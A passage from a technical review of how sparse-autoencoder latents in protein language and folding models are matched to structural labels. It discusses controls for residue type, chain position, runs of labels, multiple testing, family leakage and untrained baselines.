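| Disulfide bond, binding site, active site | Structures, other experiments and related proteins | Mixed |
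| Domain, motif, zinc finger | Curators and patterns shared by related sequences | Curated |
| Signal peptide, transit peptide | Experiments and sequence-based prediction | Curated |

Simon and Zou included helix, strand and turn in their search, but none of the three is on their list of labels that matched a latent. The most likely reason is missing labels. UniProt takes these annotations from solved structures, so a Swiss-Prot protein without one has no helix labels. Even a latent that detected helices perfectly would then get low precision, as with missing pocket labels. A fairer test would compute the labels with DSSP for every protein that has a structure and drop the proteins without one.

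A match to a domain label is still informative, because domains have characteristic folds. But a latent can detect a domain from a few conserved residues without representing anything about its shape.

### A larger model

Parsan and colleagues applied the same score to SAEs with 20,480 latents, using 476 labels and about 31 million residues. They compared two SAE designs on two sizes of ESM-2. The TopK design keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, here 100, and the Matryoshka design adds the nested groups described earlier.

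| Model and SAE | All labels above 0.5 | Domains (of 256) | Motifs (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Matryoshka | 233 (49%) | 193 | 6 |
| 3 billion parameters, TopK | 233 (49%) | 195 | 5 |
| 8 million parameters, Matryoshka | 72 (15%) | 50 | 2 |
| 8 million parameters, TopK | 95 (20%) | 72 | 3 |

Model size matters much more than SAE design. When Parsan and colleagues compared the best latent for each label, the larger model's latent scored higher on about 400 labels, with an average gain in F1 of 0.25.

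However, about five-sixths of the larger model's matches are domains, the labels on which a high modified F1 is easiest to reach. The results table breaks down only 378 of the 476 labels by category. Those categories contain every match, so none of the other 98 labels reached a modified F1 of 0.5 with any of the four SAEs. Judging by Simon and Zou's list of fields, the 98 probably include many binding sites and chemically modified residues. The increase from 72 or 95 matched labels to 233 therefore mostly shows that the larger model recognises more protein families.

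In a separate test, Parsan and colleagues checked whether an SAE keeps the information needed to predict contacts. They replaced ESM-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and computed the categorical Jacobian, the contact map derived from the model's outputs. On 50 proteins, long-range precision at L/2 stayed close to the original model's at both sizes. They report this result only as a plot.

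This result provides little information about individual latents. In the larger model, the SAE reconstructs layer 36, the last layer, from which ESM-2 computes its outputs directly. Any accurate copy of that layer would preserve the outputs, and therefore the contacts derived from them, even if no latent were related to contacts. The same caution applies to ESMFold, whose average backbone error was 3.2 Å with the reconstructed layer and 2.9 Å with the original.

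### Latents tied to one family

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), Adams, Bai and colleagues present InterProt, which focuses on the difference between protein families and general properties. They trained SAEs on the intermediate layers of ESM-2, sorted the latents by the range of proteins that activate them, and found both generic and family-specific latents. The preprint *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that many latents activate strongly only on particular families.

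Some InterProt latents help predict protein properties but match no known function. Adams and colleagues treat these latents as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms and publish a viewer for inspecting them.

Latents specific to one protein family need a different measure of recall. If a latent marks one helix perfectly in a family that makes up 0.1% of a dataset, its recall for "helix" across all proteins is below 0.001. Restricting the score to proteins where the latent fires removes this penalty, but the score then measures whether the latent's firing positions within those proteins follow the structure, rather than whether the latent detects helices.

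### Predicting a latent from the backbone

Setlur and colleagues address that narrower question by taking, for each latent, up to 500 of the proteins that activate it most and trying to predict where it activates from the shape of the chain. Under this test, a latent that marks a seventh of all helix residues can score well if their local shape distinguishes them from the rest.

They describe each residue by 44 numbers, most of them computed over a window of 21 residues centred on it. Five give the composition of the window, such as the share of hydrophobic or charged residues. The other 39 describe geometry, using only the Cα positions c in AlphaFold structures. One of the basic quantities is curvature:

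Tᵢ = (cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₋₁) / ‖cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₋₁‖,  κᵢ = ‖Tᵢ₋₁ × Tᵢ‖.

T is the direction of the chain at a residue, and κ is the sine of the angle between two successive directions. κ is 0.98 in the ideal helix described earlier and 0 in a flat zigzag, which a beta strand resembles.

Torsion measures how the chain twists out of a plane, and planarity measures how flat the window is. Another descriptor divides the straight-line distance between the ends of the window by the length of the path between them. The ratio is about 0.40 for a helix and nearly 0.9 for a strand. The contact descriptors count nearby residues that lie outside the window. Setlur and colleagues also compute curvature, torsion and planarity separately for each third of the window, and for a narrower and a wider window. This lets the descriptors distinguish the start of a helix from its middle.

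A gradient-boosted classifier then predicts which residues one latent fires on. It uses 80 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Setlur and colleagues count the latent as firing on a residue only if its value there is in the top fifth of its nonzero values. All other residues count as negatives, including those with smaller nonzero values.

To test significance, they shuffle each latent's firings within each protein 100 times, which keeps the number of firings but changes their positions, and recompute PR-AUC each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real firings.

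Testing 10,240 latents at p < 0.05 would produce about 500 false discoveries even if geometry had no connection with any latent. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the expected share of false discoveries instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / 10,240,

and accepts every latent up to that position.

With only 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value under the usual formula is 1/101. By the inequality above, at least 2,028 latents must have p-values that small before any can pass. More than 8,600 latents pass for geometry in every layer tested, so the limit doesn't matter here. For a label that only 500 latents truly match, the same procedure would probably find none without many more shuffles.

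### Significant but weakly predictive

Geometry is significant for nearly every latent but predicts few of them well. The last column below shows the proportion of all latents, calculated by multiplying the published shares.

| Layer of ESM-2 8M | Latents with significant geometry | Of those, PR-AUC below 0.3 | Of those, PR-AUC above 0.6 | Of all latents, significant with PR-AUC above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
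| 2 | 84.4% | 95.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 81.7% | 6.1% | 17% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 91.9% | 1.6% | 8% |

The PR-AUC values come from 10,000 proteins that Setlur and colleagues kept out of training. Results were similar for the middle layer of a larger model, ESM-2 35M, where 92.9% of latents had significant geometry.

Significance requires only that geometry helps predict where the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of residues, always inside helices, and helices make up 35% of residues. A classifier that could only distinguish helix from non-helix would reach a precision of 0.01/0.35, or about 0.03. That is about three times chance, and with enough firings none of 100 shuffles would match it. But 97% of the residues it picked would be wrong, because the latent fires on only a small fraction of helix residues. Whether the latent fires might also depend on a particular amino acid or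 protein family, and the descriptors contain little or no information about either.

The firing threshold lowers the score further. If geometry perfectly predicted where a latent is nonzero but not how strongly it fires, only a fifth of the residues it selected would count as firing, and PR-AUC would be 0.2. A latent scoring below 0.3 may therefore depend on backbone geometry more than its score suggests. Repeating the test with every nonzero value counted as firing would show how often this happens.

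The shuffles also make significance too easy to reach. Latents often fire on runs of neighbouring residues, and shuffling scatters these runs. A run that overlaps a helix by chance can then score higher than all the shuffled versions, because none of them contains a run.

Results for the study's other kinds of label also show that the significance threshold is easy to pass. Position in the chain, such as being in the first tenth of the sequence, is significant for 62% to 79% of latents. Labels from InterPro, a database that combines several catalogues of domains and families, are significant for 42% to 68% when scored by residue, and for about 57% when scored only by which proteins activate a latent. That lower figure doesn't show that families explain less than geometry, because shuffling whole proteins produces a typical F1 of about 0.5, which is much harder to beat than a PR-AUC of 0.007.

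PR-AUC is therefore the more useful result. At layer 4, the classifiers predict about one latent in six from geometry with a PR-AUC above 0.3, at least 30 times chance. For these latents, the classifiers rely mainly on the backbone rather than amino-acid composition. A small check against crystal structures gave similar scores.

The geometric scores also separate latents that share a curated label. Four latents at layer 4 all match the same ATPase domain, and in the human protein Q15120 each fires on a different part of it. Setlur and colleagues call two latents distinguishable if their classifiers rely on different descriptors, and find this in 59% to 78% of cases where latents share an InterPro label. This measure probably misses some differences because it records how much a classifier uses curvature but not in which direction. A latent that fires where the chain bends could look identical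 to one that fires where it is straight.

Some of the classifiers also work on proteins without curated labels. Setlur and colleagues applied them unchanged to 50,000 families known only from environmental DNA. At layer 6, 420 latents had a median PR-AUC above 0.5, and 16% of the families contained at least one latent that could be predicted from geometry with a PR-AUC above 0.5. AlphaFold's confidence scores are lower for these structures, so the labels are less reliable.

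### Latents that contact prediction depends on

A latent can correlate with backbone structure without affecting the model's predictions. Setlur and colleagues tested for an effect by gradually reducing single latents at layer 4 to zero and recomputing ESM-2's predicted contact map. Their main example is latent 373, whose firing depends most on the average sequence separation of nearby residues. Across the 20 proteins that activate it most, that average shifted steadily in the predicted map as they removed more of the latent.

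The direction of the change is unclear. According to the main text, removing latent 373 makes contacts at separations of 13 to 48 less likely, but the figure caption describes an increase at 25 to 48. In a larger run, Setlur and colleagues removed 200 latents across 947 proteins. They report that many of these removals changed the matching descriptor more than removing a control latent that fires about equally often, but the text gives no number. The experiment supports some link between these latents and contact prediction but does not establish how strong it is.

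In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) started from a contact prediction and searched for the latents responsible for it. They used InterProt's SAEs for eight layers of ESM-2.

Their method depends on a sudden change in the model's output. They hid most of a protein's sequence, leaving visible two distant segments and some residues around each. With 43 residues visible on each side, ESM-2 recovered almost none of the contacts between the two segments of the bacterial enzyme MetXA, scoring 0.02. With 44, the score jumped to 0.58. The two inputs differ only at residues 133 and 363, so the changes these residues cause inside the model must explain the jump.

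The next step was to run the model on the better input while giving one latent at one position the value it has on the worse input. A large drop in the score means the score depends on that latent at that position. MetXA has about 13 million combinations of latent and position. Keeping the 2,401 most important at their values from the better input, and setting the rest to their values from the worse input, preserved 70% of the score. For a second protein, a DNA topoisomerase, 1,801 were enough.

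Nainani and colleagues then examined the important latents by hand. At layer 4, a third of them respond to short sequence patterns. One fires two positions before an isoleucine, and it fires at residue 131 only when the isoleucine at 133 is visible. At layers 8 and 12, many respond to whole domains, often domains that MetXA doesn't have. Removing early pattern latents weakened the later domain latents, which suggests that the model identifies a family from a few short patterns and predicts contacts typical of that family.

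These latents do not have to resemble a contact map or a helix, so scoring latents against structural labels would probably miss them, even though the contact prediction depends on them.

Two proteins are limited evidence for a general mechanism, and the latents don't explain everything. An SAE's reconstruction always leaves an error, which Nainani and colleagues keep in the model as a separate term. At layer 8 of the topoisomerase, this term alone scored 0.59, close to the target of 0.60.

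They also tested 23 matches between latents and domains across the reviewed part of UniProt, and 18 had an AUROC of at least 0.95. This result supports the names they gave these latents, but each domain is rare, so a latent can have a high AUROC and still have low precision.

### Latents for pairs of residues

Folding models such as AlphaFold 2 keep a vector for every pair of residues as well as one for each residue. An SAE could be trained on the pair vectors. For a protein of L residues, each latent would then have an L × L table of values, and a scorer could treat it like an attention head, using a separation filter and precision at L. These tables would take up a lot of space because a protein of 400 residues has 160,000 ordered pairs, so 16,384 latents would produce 2.6 billion values for that protein alone.

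Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, avoid this by giving each latent one value per residue and using it to reconstruct both kinds of vector. They work with Boltz-2, a folding model that also places ligands. A matrix factorisation first summarises how each residue behaves across all its pairs. The SAE reads this summary together with the residue's own vector and produces a sparse code hᵢ. It then reconstructs the vector for the pair i, j as

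ẑᵢⱼ = A hᵢ + B hⱼ + c,

where A and B are learned matrices and c is a constant vector.

This form limits what the latents can represent. Because each residue contributes separately, the reconstruction always satisfies

ẑ₁₂ + ẑ₃₄ = ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₃₂.

Suppose one entry of the pair vector is 1 for residues in contact and 0 otherwise. If the only contacts are between residues 1 and 2 and between residues 3 and 4, the left side of the equation should be 2 and the right side 0, so the two sides can't be equal. PairSAE can therefore represent which residues tend to form contacts, but not which pairs of residues touch.

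Migliorini and colleagues choose thresholds on 7,680 protein-ligand complexes, choose the best latent for each residue label on another 2,560, and report F1 on 5,120 more. Recall is either the share of labelled residues that the latent finds or the share of labelled complexes in which it finds at least one labelled residue.

| Source of the values | Labels with F1 of at least 0.5, recall by residue | Same, recall by complex |
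|---|---|---|
| PairSAE, middle layer of Boltz-2 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, last layer of Boltz-2 | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| Units of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters | 0.8% | 19.7% |

Changing the definition of recall nearly doubles PairSAE's result and raises the ESM-2 result 25-fold. But it makes little difference for disulfide bonds, which one latent marks with an F1 of 0.79 when recall is counted by residue and 0.81 when it is counted by complex.

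The comparison with ESM-2 doesn't show that the pair vectors help, because it compares an SAE on Boltz-2 with ESM-2's raw units, and only Boltz-2 was trained on structures. The right baseline would be an ordinary SAE on Boltz-2's residue vectors alone. The labels are also mainly UniProt annotations, so the scores don't test whether any latent tracks contacts.

### Descriptions written by a language model

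Labels of any kind leave most latents unexplained, so several groups have used a general-purpose language model to describe them. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of about 40 proteins for each of 1,200 latents. The table listed each protein's Swiss-Prot entry, the latent's highest value in that protein and the positions where the latent fired. Claude wrote a description of the latent, then used it to predict the latent's highest value in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

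This test scores whole proteins, so a description that named the right family but the wrong residues could still do well. A structural score would expose the error because it compares the latent with a label at every position.

Claude also read text rather than coordinates. One of Simon and Zou's latents activates on a repeating helical arrangement of beta strands that has no Swiss-Prot annotation and occurs in proteins with unrelated functions. Claude identified the motif, but its predictions for this latent were less accurate than those for two latents tied to well-annotated families. Backbone descriptors like those of Setlur and colleagues would suit this kind of latent better.

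The largest set of latent descriptions is for ESM-C. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents 16,384 latents that cover protein biology from primary to tertiary structure. Each residue activates exactly 64 of them. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, GPT-5's descriptions fall into 14 categories. The largest category is structural motifs, with 3,096 latents, followed by ligand-binding sites. Domains account for 2,254 latents and disorder for 1,431.

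In the enzyme study, a classifier using the latents sorted 974 test enzymes into 161 classes with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard search for similar sequences. This supports the usefulness of the latents but doesn't test their descriptions, which the classifier doesn't use.

The study's stronger argument is that the latents most informative about each type of enzyme have fitting descriptions. For hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, the top latent's description refers to the geometry of a catalytic triad, three residues that carry out the reaction. But the mutual information between this latent and the hydrolase label is only 0.025, so knowing the latent's value removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The description could still be accurate, because a latent for one kind of active site would miss the many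 hydrolases that have other kinds.

To settle the question, a scorer could find every serine, histidine and aspartate arranged as a catalytic triad in solved structures, label those residues, and measure the latent's precision and recall against those labels.

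## Controls that a structural score needs

A latent that matched every catalytic triad could be responding to the three amino acids, a familiar enzyme family or the typical positions of such residues, rather than to the residues' arrangement in space. A control holds one of these factors fixed and measures how much of the score remains.

### Residue type and nearby letters

The simplest baseline for a latent is a predictor that uses only the amino-acid type. It scores each residue by the fraction of residues of that type that have the label in a separate set of proteins.

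Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained SAEs on the folding layers of ESMFold and compared single latents with this predictor. They also scored latents within each amino-acid type, so that a labelled histidine competes only with the other histidines in the same protein:

AUROC(within type) = (1/|C|) Σ AUROC(p, r),

where the sum runs over the set C of combinations of a protein p and an amino-acid type r. A latent that fires equally on every histidine gets 0.5.

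| Label | Residue type alone | Best latent by ordinary AUROC | Same latent, within type | Best latent chosen within type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycosylation | 0.972 | 0.950 | 0.563 | 0.782 |
| Active site | 0.896 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.974 |
| Metal binding | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| Modified residue | 0.845 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.802 |
| Ligand binding | 0.673 | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.761 |
| Signal peptide | 0.699 | 0.881 | 0.965 | 0.965 |

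For the first four labels, the best latent does worse than the amino-acid type alone. The glycosylation label marks asparagines that carry a sugar. If a share f of the unlabelled residues are also asparagines, a predictor that ranks all asparagines equally first has an AUROC of 1 − f/2, so an f of 5.6% gives 0.972. Within asparagines, the latent is barely better than guessing, despite its overall AUROC of 0.950.

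The last column shows that the control also matters when choosing the latent. For glycosylation, the latent with the best ordinary AUROC is an asparagine detector, while the one with the best within-type score separates some glycosylated asparagines from the rest. The scores in this column need some caution, however, because the latent that scores 0.974 for active sites has an ordinary AUROC of only 0.581. If both scores cover the same residues, the latent must have higher values on many residues of other types. That is unusual for a sparse latent, so the two averages may cover different residues.

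TapeBert's head 11-6, which attends strongly to cysteine, still needs a within-type score, but passing this test does not establish that a latent tracks structure. Glycosylation usually requires asparagine, then any residue except proline, then serine or threonine. A latent that detected this sequence pattern would pass the within-type test without any information about shape.

A predictor that sees a short window of sequence tests for this. Setlur and colleagues use MEME, a program that finds recurring patterns, on the sequence around each latent's strongest firings. The result is a table of the probability pₖ(a) of each amino acid a at each place k in the pattern. A stretch of sequence starting at residue i then scores

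S(i) = Σₖ log( pₖ(aᵢ₊ₖ) / q(aᵢ₊ₖ) ),

where q is the background frequency of each amino acid. These patterns predict 69% to 78% of latents significantly better than chance, depending on the layer. Since backbone geometry is significant for 84% to 94%, many latents must pass both tests. To separate the two explanations, a scorer can fit one predictor on the sequence window and another on the window plus the geometry, then compare them on new proteins. The window should be short, because a long one may reveal the protein's family.

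Other simple properties of residues can also predict functional labels. Catalytic residues, for example, tend to lie near the middle of a protein and to change little in evolution. Liu and colleagues used 139 proteins linked to brain disease to compare their latents with two scores that need no SAE.

| Label | Latents | Distance from the protein's centre | Evolutionary conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
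| Active site | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.927 |
| Metal binding | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.883 |
| Ligand binding | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.826 |

Conservation gives the highest AUROC for all three labels. The latents may still contain information that conservation does not, but testing that would require comparing equally conserved residues.

### Position in the chain

Some labels occur mostly in particular parts of the chain. A signal peptide, which directs a protein out of the cell, sits at the start. If a test set contains only secreted proteins, each with a signal peptide at residues 1 to 22, a latent that fires on the first 25 residues of every protein has a precision of 22/25, or 0.88, and a recall of 1, even though it responds only to position. If only one protein in five has a signal peptide, the latent's precision falls to 22/125, or 0.18.

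One control is a predictor that uses only a residue's position, such as whether it is among the first 25 residues or in the last tenth of the chain. Position alone predicts most latents in ESM-2 8M significantly better than chance, so it is a common alternative explanation for a structural score. A more direct test compares the latent's activations at the same positions in proteins with and without the label.

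Activation at the expected positions does not confirm that a latent detects the expected feature. Liu and colleagues ran a signal-peptide latent on human proteins that lacked functional-site annotations and found that 634 of 999 flagged residues lay in the first 35 positions. They count this as a plausibility check, but a latent that responded only to the start of the chain would pass it more easily.

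For pairs of residues, the corresponding factor to control for is sequence separation. Shifting all of a head's links along the chain by the same amount, from (i, j) to (i + s, j + s), preserves every separation but breaks the match to particular contacts. A head that links residues mainly because they are 6 to 11 positions apart will score about as well after the shift as before.

### Runs of equal labels

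Helices and domains are runs of residues with the same label, and latents often fire in runs too. Shuffling single residues, as Setlur and colleagues do, breaks up a latent's runs and makes the real match look more surprising than it is.

Take a chain of 30 residues with one helix at positions 11 to 20. A latent fires on residues 13 to 17, all inside the helix. If a script shuffles the latent's 30 values freely, the chance that all five firings land in the helix again is

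C(10, 5) / C(30, 5) = 252 / 142,506 = 0.002.

A circular shift instead moves the whole pattern along the chain by a random offset, and values that run off one end reappear at the other. The run of five can start at any of 30 positions, and it lies entirely inside the helix for six of them, so the chance is 6/30, or 0.20, about a hundred times higher. Block shuffling cuts the chain into segments and rearranges them.

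| Way of making the null | Chance that all five firings land in the helix |
|---|---|
| Shuffle single residues | 0.002 |
| Shuffle six blocks of 5 | 0.07 |
| Circular shift | 0.20 |
| Shuffle three blocks of 10 | 0.33 |

Blocks of 5 give a lower chance than the shift because the block boundary between residues 15 and 16 cuts the latent's run in two. Blocks of 10 keep the run whole but allow it only three positions. The documentation for the statistics library *infomeasure-rs* (2026) recommends matching the block length to the distance over which neighbouring values stay correlated. For helix labels, this means blocks at least as long as a typical helix.

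The same library counts only null scores strictly above the real score. Nothing can beat five hits out of five, so its p-value would be 0 under every null in the table. A safer formula also counts ties and includes the real arrangement:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (1 + number of null scores).

One short protein can't provide strong evidence under the stricter null. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes the same problem with brain recordings, where small shifts leave the signal almost aligned and a short recording has too few independent shifts. Protein studies can avoid this problem by combining many proteins and drawing a separate shift for each. The chance would be 0.20², or 0.04, for two unrelated proteins like the one above, and 0.0016 for four.

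Preserving runs can make a test either stricter or more lenient. *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (2014) illustrates this with coin tosses. Permuting the tosses in pairs raises the p-value if neighbouring tosses tend to match and lowers it if they tend to differ. Exposure along a surface helix can alternate every few residues, so a latent that follows exposure may not fire in runs.

Circular shifts also erase any tendency of a latent to fire near one end of the chain, so the position control is still needed. Comparing a latent's values in one protein with the labels of an unrelated protein of similar length preserves both its runs and their positions. This comparison is also more useful for domain labels, because if a domain covers 80% of a chain, almost any shift leaves most of the latent's firings inside it.

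### The best of 10,240 latents

Even with a suitable null for each latent, the best of thousands will score well by chance. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if a label covers K of N residues and every latent fires on K residues at random. Precision, recall and F1 are then all h/K, where h is the number of hits, and

P(h) = C(K, h) × C(N − K, K − h) / C(N, K).

Among M independent latents, the expected F1 of the best one is

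(1/K) × Σ [1 − (1 − P(at least k hits))ᴹ], summed over k from 1 to K.

If 10 of 1,000 residues are labelled, a latent that fires at random has a 0.4% chance of hitting at least two of them. Among 10,240 such latents, about 40 should hit at least two, and there is a 57% chance that at least one hits three. The expected best F1 is 0.26, although the average latent scores 0.01. The base rate is 1% throughout the next table.

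| Labelled residues | All residues | Average F1 by chance | Expected best F1 of 10,240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The rarest labels are therefore the most likely to produce high scores by chance. With two labelled residues, a search through random latents has about a 40% chance of finding one that hits both, which is a perfect score and well above the F1 of 0.5 that Simon and Zou require. Trying several firing thresholds raises the best score expected by chance, as do runs of adjacent labelled residues. If 100 labelled residues form ten runs of ten, and the latents fire in similar runs, the set behaves more like one with 10 labelled residues than one with 100.

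Scoring latents on held-out proteins removes the selection bias. A latent chosen by luck has an expected F1 of 0.01 on new proteins, while a real detector should score about as well as before. Liu and colleagues choose latents on one half of their proteins and score them on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat. Every protein therefore contributes to the final score, but never to the score of a latent it helped to choose.

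Selection bias returns if a study reports only the labels that scored well on the held-out set. Suppose a search picks a random latent for each of 433 labels, and each label applies to 10 of the 1,000 held-out residues. On average, between one and two of the latents would reach a held-out F1 of 0.2 or more by chance. Setting a minimum number of residues per label before the search prevents most such cases.

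### Counting families

Residues from related proteins are not independent evidence. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 residues with a precision of 0.8. If the firings were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 0.013. But if 100 firings come from each of ten protein families, and the latent is right on every one in eight families and wrong on every one in the other two, there are effectively only ten observations, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or 0.13.

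A study should therefore report how many protein families support a match, average within each family before averaging across them, and resample whole families to get an error range. Liu and colleagues resample whole proteins, which accounts for dependence between residues in the same chain but not between related proteins.

Their filter for relatives is also loose. It divides the number of five-letter segments that two proteins share by the number of distinct segments across both, with a cutoff of 0.30. If the proteins have the same length and their differences are spread evenly, a fraction p⁵ of segments match at sequence identity p, so the ratio is p⁵/(2 − p⁵). It reaches 0.30 only at about 86% identity. Two proteins at 50% identity would score 0.016 and pass the filter.

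Related proteins can also make a comparison between two models uninformative. Liu and colleagues tested whether latents could be used to find proteins with the same CATH fold. Of the 2,378 test proteins, 2,243 had a relative with the same label and more than 50% sequence identity, so recognising close relatives would nearly always be enough to find a match. Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion from the result.

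Leakage can occur even between mutations of the same protein. Some latents seemed to predict how much a mutation destabilises a protein, but the AUROC fell to 0.55 when Liu and colleagues kept all mutations of the same protein on one side of the split.

### What the folding layers add

When a folding model's latents match a label, the information may come from the language model that supplies the folding model's input. ESMFold's folding module has 48 blocks, and each updates a vector of 1,024 numbers for every residue and one of 128 numbers for every pair of residues. Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on both kinds of vector at five of these blocks, with 8,192 latents for residues and 4,096 for pairs.

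A comparison of two logistic regressions measured what the folding layers add. One was fitted on the last-layer activations of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and the other on the same activations plus the folding latents. For labels on residue pairs, the activation inputs were the two residues' vectors, sᵢ and sⱼ, and their elementwise product.

| Label | ESM-2 alone | With folding latents | Gain in AUROC |
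|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between two residues | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
| Continuation of a pairing between strands | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
| Parallel or antiparallel strands | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
| Metal binding | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Strand | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 |
| Active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
| Ligand binding | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 |
| Burial | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

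Extra inputs can change a regression's score even if they carry no information. As a control, Liu and colleagues shuffled the folding latents across examples before adding them, and AUROC changed by at most 0.010. With the unshuffled latents, only the three labels on pairs and metal binding gained more than 0.010, and metal binding did so narrowly.

The strand-orientation test has the best control for distance. Liu and colleagues compared only pairs at similar distances, and the parallel and antiparallel pairs differed by just 0.05 Å on average. Distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.511, so the latents must carry some information about orientation.

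The contact result is less clear. Rao et al. and Zhang et al. found that ESM-2's attention heads and outputs predict contacts well, so an AUROC of 0.636 greatly understates how much contact information the language model contains. The regression uses only a weighted sum of products of matching coordinates, Σ wₖsᵢₖsⱼₖ, whereas an attention head can compare any coordinate of one residue with any coordinate of the other. The gain of 0.318 is therefore over this readout of the last layer, not over the whole language model.

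Liu and colleagues found a similar result when they predicted the distance between two residues. The ESM-2 readout had an R² of −0.11, which is worse than always guessing the average distance. Sequence separation alone had an R² of 0.03, and the pair latents reached 0.69. A readout that does worse than sequence separation has failed to generalise, so its low score is only weak evidence that the information was missing.

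For secondary structure, Liu and colleagues conclude that the language model already supplies the information that a single-residue readout can use. They tested strands but not helices in this comparison, and the strand score of 0.961 left little room for improvement. The burial score had more room but didn't improve either, which supports their view that the ceiling isn't the only reason for the lack of gain. A strand latent in ESMFold's folding layers is therefore poor evidence that those layers computed the strand.

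Liu and colleagues also report that burial becomes easier to detect from latents deeper in the folding layers, and infer that these layers compute burial. The table suggests that the folding layers may instead make burial easier to read from a single latent, without adding information that ESM-2 lacked.

### Untrained baselines

An untrained baseline tests whether training produced the match. Either the protein model or the SAE can be left untrained, depending on which one's training is being tested.

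Lu and colleagues checked each of RumiFold's latents against 562 labels for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. A latent received a label only if it predicted that label on held-out proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size did. In the version trained on protein function, 13.7% of latents received a label, compared with 1.1% in an untrained SAE. If the trained SAE produces chance matches at the same rate, about 8% of its labelled latents got their labels by chance.

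This comparison shows that training the SAE matters, but it doesn't show that learning to fold matters. In an SAE trained on RumiFold's input from ESM-C, 21.3% of latents had labels, more than in any SAE trained on RumiFold itself. Lu and colleagues attribute the extra matches mostly to protein families. To test the protein model, a study has to randomise the model's weights and train a new SAE on the randomised model, as Simon and Zou did when they shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and found no matches.

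Partly trained SAEs are a harder baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested such baselines on models of ordinary text. One fixed the SAE's output directions at random values and trained the rest. Another let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single latents matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). An SAE can therefore produce latents that match labels without finding the directions the model uses. The result may not carry over to proteins, but a fixed-direction baseline for RumiFold would be more demanding than one with no training.

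Randomly initialised protein models can also preserve a good deal of structure from their input. The activations of a randomly initialised language model likewise retain information about which words it received. In *SAEBench* (2025), a classifier reading such activations was right 84% of the time, compared with 94% for one reading a trained model's activations.

In an extreme hypothetical case, a protein model only assigns a random vector to every possible segment of six residues. To look for structure, a researcher maps the similarity between the vectors at every pair of positions. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible segments, so a 400-residue protein is very unlikely to contain the same one twice by chance. Long random vectors for different segments are nearly perpendicular, so the map of an ordinary protein is blank apart from its diagonal.

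If the protein consists of two identical 200-residue domains, every segment in the first domain recurs 200 positions later, and the map shows a clear second line parallel to the diagonal. The line correctly shows the repeated domain even though the model has learned nothing.

Such a line could even match contacts. In some repeat proteins, each repeat forms a strand that lies next to the same strand in the following repeat, so equivalent residues are about 5 Å apart. If the repeats were identical, as they can be in a designed protein, the random model's line would match many of these contacts. Running an untrained network on the same proteins would expose the problem, because its map would contain the same line.

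### Renaming the amino acids

Another control changes the input instead of the model. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) apply a one-to-one substitution of amino acids to every sequence in a family. For example, every lysine becomes tryptophan and every glutamate becomes glycine.

Renaming the amino acids does not change their coevolution. In the earlier example of residues 20 and 75, tryptophan and glycine replace lysine and glutamate, and the mutual information is still 1 bit. A method that uses only the statistics of the alignment's columns therefore predicts the same contacts.

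Batra and Keluskar prove this for two classical methods. One of them writes each amino acid as a vector of zeros with a single 1, computes the covariance matrix C of the alignment, and inverts it after adding a small penalty λ. Renaming reorders the coordinates through a permutation matrix Q, so

(QᵀCQ + λI)⁻¹ = Qᵀ(C + λI)⁻¹Q.

Each pair of positions has a 21 × 21 block of numbers (20 amino acids plus the gap). The block is reordered but keeps its overall magnitude, which determines the contact score. The proof requires that the penalty be the same for every amino acid and that the alignment's gaps not be renamed.

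Protein language models fail this test. Batra and Keluskar took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs at separations of 12 or more and measured how many remained in the top L/2 after renaming the amino acids. They used one random set of substitutions and one that stayed within groups of chemically similar amino acids, such as lysine and arginine. The second set changed only 15 of the 20 types because the other five had no close partner.

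| Method | Random renaming | Renaming within similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance method | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |

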